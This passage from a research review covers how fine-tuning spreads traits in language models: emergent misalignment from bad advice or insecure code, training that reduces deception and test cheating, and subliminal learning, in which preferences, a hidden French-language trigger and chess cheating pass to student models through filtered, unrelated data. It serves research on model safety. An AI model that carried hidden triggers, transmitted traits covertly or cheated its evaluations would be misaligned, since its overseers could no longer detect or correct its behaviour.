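Another model rated how evil the fine-tuned models' answers to each test prompt were. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew answers rated more evil. The average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and its answer's evil rating was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

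The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts individual answers. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. They also used the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support. They could use a model's activations on test prompts before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Training and test prompts with more similar activations also tended to change in more similar ways.

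Li and colleagues changed the format of the examples but kept the content the same, rewriting advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, which is difficult to explain if the model learns only from the examples' harmful content.

Similarity and personas may still describe two parts of the same process. The distance between prompts can predict where misaligned answers will appear, but it does not explain why training makes them misaligned. Wang and colleagues trained models on either correct or incorrect answers to the same medical questions. The prompts in both datasets were therefore equally distant from any test prompt, yet only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. The persona explanation accounts for this difference, and the misaligned persona could also be more active when a prompt resembles the training data.

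The two views conflict if a persona affects all prompts equally. The correlation with distance is evidence against such a uniform effect, and so is the behavior of the security-class model, which was misaligned only on questions that resembled its training data. Dubiński and colleagues interpret such models as having conditional personas, which appear only in certain contexts.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with original models instructed to be evil. The average correlation between distance and evil answers was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the instructions. They conclude that the fine-tuned models had not acquired a general evil persona. However, the −0.08 is an average of correlations ranging from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another, so the instructions had an inconsistent effect rather than no effect.

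Results from Olmo 3.1 32B more strongly challenge the claim that all misaligned models share one activation direction. The directions for bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of about 0.77, but the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised it to 15.3%. These results rule out a single direction common to every dataset, at least in this model, but the datasets could still share a subspace, since two directions in the same subspace can be at right angles to each other.

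### How measurement affects the rates

These studies are hard to compare because they measured misalignment differently. Haseeb and Tahir required a coherence score of at least 70 instead of 50, and Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition of misalignment than the original team. In Nadaf's experiments, the scoring model gave only about ten different alignment scores, so the misalignment rate depended heavily on how often it gave one particular score below the threshold.

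*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the reported rate of misalignment changed substantially when researchers rescored the same answers with a different scoring model or threshold. That work also found that the usual scores do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark, EMERGE, uses 3,202 items to measure eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. It excludes items on the subject of the training data and tests ability separately.

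For each behaviour, the score compares the rate r before fine-tuning with the rate r′ afterwards:

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

If deceptive answers rise from 60% to 80%, the shift is 0.5, because half of the possible increase has occurred. A rise from 0% to 20% gives a shift of 0.2. This adjustment makes increases in already common behaviours look larger, so it is useful to check the raw rates too.

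The team fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with harmless answers. These controls produced almost no misalignment, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general could explain the increases.

The average shift ranged from 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its shift may not be misalignment. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8 changed so little because only 16 of its 64 layers contain the type of attention that their LoRA method modifies. Its near-zero shift may therefore reflect the training method rather than general resistance. The team trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

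The original eight questions still give a good estimate of the overall size of the effect (their rank correlation with the average shift is 0.84), but they are less informative about which behaviours have changed. Of the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of zero on the original questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

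### Training good behaviour in one domain

If bad examples can strengthen a general trait, good ones may too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote artificial conversations in 12 domains, each calling for one of 15 traits, such as honesty, openness to correction or caution about irreversible harm. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. They trained one model on a standard reinforcement learning mixture and another on the same mixture with 5% replaced by these conversations, using the same amount of compute for both.

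The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, including tests of deception and cheating on programming tasks. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

In a more demanding test, the 5% contained only conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects, 14 of them significantly. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Its score for general misalignment improved from 84.0% to 87.7%, which could be chance (p = 0.27). Training without any health or science conversations also improved scores on health evaluations. In OpenAI's announcement of the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues compare the health-only result with the company's earlier finding that training on bad health advice makes models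 broadly misaligned.

In another control, similar to the security-class experiment, the team kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the beneficial traits. This model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the one rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. As with insecure code, the subject of the data was not enough to cause the broader change, which here depended on which answers the reward favoured.

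Some of the gain may come from greater caution. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday conversations. However, when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the questions that both models answered, the new model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations. Alternatively, the model may have learned to recognise tests. It improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations based on real user data, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

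The study does not show that a single trait caused all these improvements. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of only 0.11, so a model that does well on one may do poorly on another. The new model was also better at science questions and programming, which suggests some of the benefit was not specific to alignment. The error bars cover variation between test answers but not between training runs.

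The beneficial training also made the model harder to steer towards harm. On five health and mental-health evaluations, an instruction to give bad medical guidance lowered its average score by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the model trained on the standard mixture. An instruction to be careful and helpful raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the beneficial training had not simply made the model less responsive to instructions.

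Fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave a similar but less conclusive result. On three evaluations outside health, scores fell by an average of 0.10 for the model with beneficial training and 0.36 for a comparison model. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the standard data, which made up 95% of the mixture, might have provided some or all of the protection.

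## Traits passed on through unrelated text

Fine-tuning can change a model's general behaviour even if the training data contain no visible trace of that behaviour. In the best-known case, from *Subliminal Learning* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers, and it also developed a preference for owls.

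### From a preference to numbers and back

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original procedure:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) such as "You love cats."
2. Ask it to continue short lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
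4. Fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student is the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

In one of their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they found it for only four animals (cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes). Code and written reasoning also worked in place of numbers. The preference did not pass between models with different origins, such as from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also had language models inspect the data for signs of the trait, without success.

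### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, a small gradient step by the student towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, cannot to first order move the student's parameters away from the teacher's.

Let Δ_T be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. On a given input, this changes the model's outputs by about JΔ_T, where J is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each parameter. If the student's loss is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is

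Δ_S ≈ η JᵀJΔ_T

and the dot product of the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a squared length multiplied by a positive learning rate, so it can't be negative, whatever the input is about.

For example, suppose a model has one output and two parameters, with J = (1, 2). The teacher's parameters have moved by (0.1, −0.02), which raises its output by 0.06. With η = 0.5, the student moves by 0.5 × 0.06 × (1, 2) = (0.03, 0.06). The student's second parameter moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two changes is still positive, at 0.0018, and their cosine is about 0.26.

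If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step, Δ_T points against the gradient of the trait's loss. The first-order rule then implies that the student's step also lowers that loss, or at least doesn't raise it. The loss on the numbers and the loss on the trait have compatible gradients because the numbers came from a model already trained towards the trait.

The theorem does not give the size of the effect. The dot product can be zero if the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for the chosen inputs. The theorem also covers only a small step of plain gradient descent, while most language-model training takes many steps with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter. Rescaling can make the dot product negative. In the example, multiplying the second parameter's step by ten would change it to −0.009.

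The main experiments depart from the theorem in two other ways. A teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so there is no Δ_T in the weights for the student to follow. Filtering changes which of the teacher's outputs the student imitates. The theorem doesn't cover models with different starting weights, so it doesn't rule out transfer between them.

### Why it takes so much data

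In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler case. The teacher's trait was a steering vector, which is a direction added to the model's activations as it runs. The researchers trained only a steering vector in the student, so they could compare it directly with the teacher's.

They show that the student's first step is about ηFΔ_T, where Δ_T is now the teacher's vector and F is the Fisher matrix for the number task. This step favours the directions that affect number predictions most, so it may resemble the teacher's vector only slightly. Further steps gradually correct the distortion. In a direction where the curvature of the number task is λ, the share of the teacher's vector that the student has recovered after k steps is

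1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

If ηλ is 0.01, the student recovers 63% in 100 steps. If it is 0.0001, the student recovers only 1%.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses tokens sampled from the teacher, not its full probabilities, which adds noise. Their formulas imply that with N tokens, full recovery leaves a typical error of about 1/√(λN) in a direction with curvature λ. A direction with a hundredth of the curvature therefore needs 100 times as many tokens for the same accuracy.

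With access to the teacher's full probabilities, the student recovered most of the vector from 500 number sequences. After 10,000 steps, it had recovered 99% in the directions with the highest curvature and 77% in those with the lowest. With sampled tokens, the match remained much poorer even with tens of thousands of sequences. New answers to old prompts helped as much as answers to new prompts, which also suggests that the extra data mainly average out noise.

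### Which numbers matter

Zur and colleagues proposed token entanglement as an explanation. A model's output layer has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of an unrelated token such as "087". Training on "087" could then make "owl" more likely. This is a form of the interference between overlapping features described earlier.

Entanglement may contribute, but it isn't necessary. As Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data, and the preference still passed to the student. Entanglement also doesn't explain why a student that prefers cats never names them as its least favourite animal, because a simple increase in the probability of "cat" should affect both answers.

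Schrodi and colleagues instead found that the effect depends on a small set of divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. After "412, 5", for example, a teacher that prefers cats might most often continue with 3 and one that prefers owls with 7. Excluding these tokens from the loss eliminated the effect. This result identifies which tokens matter but does not explain how learning to predict a 3 produces a preference for cats.

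The signal may lie in the order of the numbers or only in how often each appears. Randomly shuffling the numbers across answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, so their order seems to matter in those models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a different result in Pythia-160M, a small model without instruction training. They counted how often the teacher began its answers with each number, then drew new sequences at random with the same frequencies. These sequences retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo-1B.

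### Whether the student learns a steering vector

Blank and colleagues propose that the teacher's system prompt acts like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar one. They calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with and without the instruction about the animal. The student's vector was the average difference between its activations before and after fine-tuning.

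The two vectors became closely aligned during training, while alignment stayed at about 0.1 in control students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. Removing the teacher's vector while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the new preference. Adding the student's vector to the original model reproduced much of the preference without any fine-tuning.

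The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen, students tended to acquire stronger preferences for the animals where a vector could directly produce a stronger preference (rank correlation 0.75). Preferences for the four animals where the vector had no effect did not transfer. However, Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in Pythia but could no longer detect it after accounting for how strongly each teacher preferred its animal.

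Hadley and Gultepe found steering vectors only in students whose teachers had been steered. With prompted teachers, the students of Llama 3.1 8B adopted the preference even more strongly, but their activations did not shift along the animal's vector. The two studies define the vector differently. Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", so it might not match the change that a system prompt causes. But they also failed to train a steering vector directly on numbers from prompted teachers. A single vector therefore seems to explain some cases better than others.

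Some researchers argue that the link between animals and numbers is mostly accidental. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. If the link depended on learned associations, such as cats having nine lives, noise should have weakened it. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This supports the idea that arbitrary features of shared weights can carry a trait, although noise might also make a model easier to change in general.

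*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that similar traits often have related effects, although on this view they need not produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong built transfer matrices, each covering 30 cities, animals or colours, by measuring how much each teacher's data raised the log-probability of each possible answer. A teacher told to prefer emerald could make the student favour green more than emerald. In all 30 experimental conditions, transfer between different traits was stronger within groups, such as shades of one colour, than between groups.

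The teacher's own trait gained the most in 24.7% of 900 cases, compared with about 3% if the ranking of 30 traits were random. In the other 75.3%, some other trait gained more. Related traits may also have similar effects on text that has no meaningful connection to them. For example, if the instructions about emerald and green shift the model's activations in similar ways, they can shift its choice of numbers in similar ways too.

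The matrices can also be used to compare explanations. The activation change caused by the teacher's prompt, when added to the original model, predicted the pattern of transfer fairly well, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 across 12 settings. A measure based on token entanglement had correlations between −0.04 and 0.29.

### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA. LoRA's rank sets how many independent directions each added matrix can use. In the wolf experiment, the share of answers that mentioned wolves was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. For other animals, the effect was strongest at different ranks. In these experiments, the effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights.

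The preference also depended on the system prompt. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with its training prompt, which began "You are Qwen", compared with 19.9% when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT and 12.9% with no system prompt. Activating the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Much of the preference apparently depended on words that appeared in both training and testing.

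Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they trained all the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found that transfer with LoRA also required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. With plain gradient descent, a few parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates and obscured the weaker signal from the teacher's vector.

Tang and colleagues have since produced transfer in Pythia-160M by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. This shows that neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser is necessary, but not that full fine-tuning transfers traits as readily in larger models. The negative results may also depend on the settings used. For example, Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe's students of prompted Llama teachers named the target animal almost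 every time.

### Skills and hidden triggers

A prompt can easily produce a preference for an animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether students could also acquire more complex behaviour, and found that the effect can extend well beyond simple preferences. They used LoRA for every student, so their results do not show whether LoRA is necessary for the effect.

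In the hardest test, the teacher learned from 50,000 examples to imitate a small, randomly weighted neural network that turned four whole numbers into four others. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general questions. The team removed any of its output that contained digits or words from the original task, which left 260,000 examples for the student. Three other experiments used different models, tasks and data.

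| Behaviour the teacher had | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the random network (share of variance explained) | 0.27 (best linear formula) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Counting letters (accuracy) | 27.3% (starting model) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | 0.0% (prompts with male names) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat at computer chess | 10.9% (starting model) | 58.3% | Nearly always |

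No function like the random network could have been in the student's pretraining data. The student still beat the linear formula on it, so it must have learned something about the network's more complex behaviour. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

This transfer required more information than ordinary text contains. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible tokens at each position, not just the token the teacher output. When trained on only the output tokens, the student still learned to answer with four numbers but explained none of the variance. Letter counting and the French trigger did transfer through ordinary text, although the French trigger required 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000.

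The team also trained steering vectors directly on the two skills. For the random network, the best vector matched the student on ordinary test inputs (0.39 against 0.38). When they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's score fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. In letter counting, the vector reached 48.8%, but it failed completely on problems where the correct count was above the range in its training data, while the student got 11.1% of those problems right.

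These results are evidence against a single steering vector as a complete explanation. They do not rule out a more flexible version of that explanation, because each vector acted at only one layer and one position in the text. Letter counting also failed to transfer to a different model, Nemotron, which scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on answers from an ordinary Qwen model.

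### Teachers and students with different pretraining

Tang and colleagues used versions of Pythia-160M to vary starting weights, pretraining data and data order separately. They had to retrain some models because released versions that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to have the same ones.

Teachers were fine-tuned on 50 sentences about a favourite animal, and students on 10,000 of the teachers' number sequences. For each pair of models, control students were also trained on numbers from the untuned version of the teacher. A run counted as a success only if its student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control for that pair and animal.

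| Teacher and student | Runs | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Same model | 6,000 | 96.8% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 12,120 | 47.3% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 6,000 | 15.9% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 26,879 | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | | |
| Same model | 1,050 | 86.4% | 9.6 |
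| Same starting weights, different data | 2,100 | 37.4% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same data | 1,050 | 47.7% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 2,100 | 36.5% | 2.5 |
| **Other pairs** | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 9,600 | 17.7% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 5,520 | 14.0% | 2.5 |

In a typical Pythia pair, about ten students would score higher than every control by chance if students and controls were interchangeable. Such a pair had ten teachers and 30 sets of training settings for the students, giving 300 students and 30 controls.

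The team used a permutation test to check whether the real counts were larger than chance would produce. They grouped runs with the same pair of models and the same settings, so that each group had one control. They then relabelled a random run in each group as the control, found the new highest control for each pair, and recounted the successes. Repeating this 20,000 times gave the distribution of counts expected if the teacher's preference made no difference.

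For identical Pythia models, the real count was 5,806, while 95% of the shuffled counts were at or below 258. In every row of the table, the real count exceeded all 20,000 shuffled counts, giving a p-value of about 0.00005. The p-values are probably too low, because students with the same teacher and animal learned from the same numbers, but the test shuffled their labels independently. This matters little for a count as high as 5,806, but it makes the results for the weakest conditions less certain.

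The test shows that transfer occurs under at least some settings, but it does not measure how often transfer would occur in practice. The success rates depend on which settings the team tried and on the highest control in each pair. Separate comparisons of average transfer confirmed that sharing starting weights helped in Pythia even when the data order differed. In OLMo, the comparisons showed no clear advantage from sharing starting weights when the models were not identical.

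Traits can pass between models with different starting weights, so transfer does not require a shared starting point. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not show that one is necessary. One possible reason for the transfer is that models trained on similar text learn some of the same associations between numbers and words. The effects were usually small, and the strongest ones in Pythia often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

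In a second set of experiments, the students wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The preference then passed between different Pythia-160M models about as well as between identical ones. Those probabilities cover animal names even when the text contains none. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names greatly reduced the transfer. Almost none remained when a Pythia-160M model taught a Pythia-410M model, so most of that transfer depended on the animal names rather than on unrelated information.

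Transfer through numbers was often asymmetric, like the effects between training domains. Tang and colleagues compared versions of the same model saved at different points in pretraining and found that some were better teachers than students. In Pythia, a formula that multiplied one factor for the teacher by another for the student, and corrected for how close together the two versions were, accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer.

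The clearest evidence that the relationship between models matters comes from training different students on the same number sequences. In 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and all 15 OLMo comparisons, the student that shared the teacher's original model acquired a stronger preference at every point measured in training. The data was identical, so it can't explain the difference. The content of insecure code or incorrect medical advice gives some reason to expect a change in behaviour, but in subliminal learning the effect of a dataset can depend on which weights produced it and how closely they match those of the model being trained.

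## Experiments that separate shared structure from coincidence

When training on one dataset changes a model's score on another task, the cause may be chance, an incidental feature of the data such as its format, something the model learned elsewhere, or the shared internal structure that the researchers hypothesized. Careful researchers test these possibilities in roughly that order, because looking for the circuit behind an effect is pointless if a second run wouldn't reproduce it.

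### The noise floor

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed end with different scores. The spread of such scores is the noise floor. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages of two groups of n runs has a standard error of

σ√(2/n)

Suppose σ is 1 point and the model trained on the source dataset scores 2 points above the control. With one run of each, the standard error is 1.41, so the gap is only 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about 16% of the time. With five runs of each, the same gap is 3.2 standard errors, and the figure falls to about 0.2%. (It is about 1.3% if the researchers have to estimate σ from the same ten runs.)

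Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training corpora. They then retrained one configuration with two new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had written down.

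The usual error bar, ±3.4 points for 1,000 questions, covers only the variation due to the choice of test questions. It would not have shown the variation between training runs, which was estimated to be about twice as large.

To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level, a study needs about

n = 2 × (3.24 σ / Δ)²

runs of each kind. With σ at 4.4, that means 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for one of 3.2. In the example with σ at 1 and a gap of 2 points, it means six. Three runs also give only a rough idea of σ itself. The 95% interval for the Greek models ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

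Each column of a transfer matrix needs its own noise floor, because some measures vary much more between runs than others. In the same three runs, the models reasoned in Greek every time and the typical length of their reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words, but the share of answers that did not follow the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) compared small models pretrained with different seeds and found that results on questions from HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge varied more than results on questions from other tests.

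The source data can also change how much predictions vary between training runs. In small experiments, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) identified training examples whose removal hardly changed the average prediction but greatly increased this variation. Comparing only average predictions would not detect such an effect.

### Many comparisons at once

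A transfer matrix with 10 sources and 10 targets has 90 cells off the diagonal. If no dataset affected any other task, about 4.5 of those cells would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. A researcher who picked out the most surprising cells to explain could therefore be explaining only noise.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here from 0.05 to 0.00056. A cell must then be about 3.5 standard errors from zero, so the 2-point gap with five runs of each kind would no longer pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of reported results that are false. It suits a first search if the researchers then retest the selected cells with new seeds.

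Neither correction helps if the control model scores too high or too low by chance. Every cell in a column uses the same control, so a control that is 2 points too low makes every source look 2 points more helpful. The control is therefore worth repeating more often than any single source.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models with modified architectures to a baseline trained on three seeds. Six scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, but only two passed the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons, and one of those two failed to train at a larger size. The evidence for the other, Softpick, is weaker than this result suggests because the correction treated a standard deviation estimated from three runs as exact. A test that allowed for this uncertainty, using three runs of Softpick, gave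 p = 0.0053, which becomes 0.10 after correcting for the 19 comparisons.

### Controls for a property of the data

A repeatable effect can have a different cause from the one proposed. To test the proposed cause, researchers can use a matched control, a comparison dataset that differs from the source dataset only in the property under test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained models on the quarter of their reasoning examples with the best structure, and these models scored 69.5, the same as models trained on all the examples. Models trained on a random quarter scored 69.0, only 0.5 points lower than those trained on the selected quarter.

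The measurement also has to match. All 12 of their fine-tuned models seemed to lose about 3 points in commonsense reasoning. When the pair asked the same questions in a more restricted answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Repeating the experiment 12 times had not revealed the bias because every repetition contained it.

In a dose-response test, researchers keep the amount of data fixed and vary the share that has the property. If the property matters, the effect should change with that share. The number of training steps stays constant, so it cannot explain a trend. The trend may not be linear. In experiments described earlier, recall of invented biographies stayed near zero until the biographies reached a certain share of the mixture, and bracket training helped at first but later did harm. A flat result over a narrow range of doses is therefore weak evidence against an effect.

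Shuffling keeps the pieces of a dataset but breaks the relationship between them. If an effect persists when researchers swap answers between examples, as Caruana did in the steering experiment, it does not depend on the answers being right. Shuffling the words within each text also destroys the grammar. Using both kinds of shuffling helps show which level of structure the effect depends on.

Researchers can also delete the data that have the property, but performance might then drop only because the model has less training data. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, controlled for this with random deletions of the same size. They trained a model with 152 million parameters on web text and four kinds of arithmetic data. The training data included problems that required multiplying and then adding, while the 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying. Each deletion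 removed an eighth of the data from a later part of training.

| Data deleted | Test problems solved (average of three runs) |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single sums | 126 |
| Programs | 139 |
| Explanations in words | 144 |

The model clearly needed the worked examples, but perhaps only to learn the test's format. No other data used that format, so without them the model may have been unable to present an answer. Deleting web text improved the score by 15 problems, but it also raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57%, so the improvement does not show that web text interferes with arithmetic.

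### Where the information came from

A model may also know the answer to a target question from somewhere other than the source dataset. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts learned in English become available in Persian. They further trained an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian text, with some English mixed in to limit forgetting. They then tested 500 facts, such as where Einstein died, in both languages, checking whether the model rated the correct answer above four wrong ones.

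A correct answer in Persian could come from the English data, from the Persian data, or from a shallow clue, such as a Persian-sounding name that suggests an Iranian city. To block learning from the Persian data, the team removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of a fact. To make shallow clues less useful, they chose wrong answers that resembled the right one, such as other Iranian cities. As a control, they trained another model after removing a similar amount of Persian text, chosen at random from sentences that mentioned neither the subjects nor the answers.

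The table shows accuracy in Persian (%), for all the facts and separately for those that each model got right or wrong in English.

| Persian training data | All facts | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Full text | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
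| All sentences with the subject removed | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |

Removing random text made almost no difference, so the lower scores in the last two rows are not due to a smaller dataset. When only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer were removed, the model still did fairly well on facts it did not know in English, probably because it could connect a subject in one sentence with an answer in the next.

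With every mention of the subject removed, the model answered 39.9% of the facts it knew in English correctly in Persian, compared with 27.5% before any Persian training. If it still guessed correctly 27.5% of the time on facts that did not transfer, about 17% of the facts transferred, since (39.9 − 27.5) / (100 − 27.5) ≈ 0.17. Without these controls, a researcher could have mistaken the 59.7% in the second row for the rate of transfer.

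Some of the remaining gain could come from better guessing, because the original model could hardly read Persian. A model trained only on the filtered Persian text would have been a useful control. But better guessing should also have helped with the facts that the model got wrong in English, and accuracy on those barely changed. Accuracy also rose with the number of times a fact's subject appeared in the English data. It stayed near its lowest level for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times and was 46% to 51% for those that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times.

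### Influence functions

Deleting data and retraining is too expensive to repeat for every example. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test example z′ would change if one training example z were removed. As Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence*, the usual formula is

influence = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) and g(z′) are the gradients of the loss on the two examples at the end of training, and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. A positive value means removing z would raise the loss on z′, so z was helping. Dividing the value by the number of training examples gives the predicted change in loss.

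The formula is the dot product from the first-order rule with H⁻¹ added. H⁻¹ gives less weight to directions of high curvature, because the rest of the training data keep the model almost fixed along them. In the earlier example, the gradients (1, 2) and (2, −2) had a dot product of −2, which indicates interference. If the curvature is 1 along the first parameter and 100 along the second, the influence is 1 × 2 / 1 + 2 × (−2) / 100 = 1.96. The training example now appears helpful, because the conflict is in a parameter that the example could hardly move.

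The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, which is usually false for neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats influence as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it. The Hessian of a large model is also too big to invert, so researchers use approximations. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended these to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests.

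Researchers can check the estimates by retraining the model. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed a random 1% of the training data, predicted the new loss from the influence scores, and retrained without those examples to measure the actual loss. They repeated this for many random subsets and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, called the linear datamodeling score. Their method traces each example's effect through every step of the original run instead of using the Hessian formula. The method scored 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma 2B, while two older methods did no better than chance. Its accuracy fell as they removed more data because it is a linear approximation.

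These predictions concern a single run, with the seed and the order of the data held fixed. Lee and colleagues applied the same method to pretraining and got scores of 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps. Over a full run of a smaller model, the calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to handle, and a stabilised version scored only about 0.2. Rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to runs with other seeds, batch sizes or optimisers (correlations of −0.01 to 0.09), but patterns for whole kinds of data did. Worked examples and single sums were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. Their average influence was therefore close to zero, even though deleting the worked examples stopped the model from learning.

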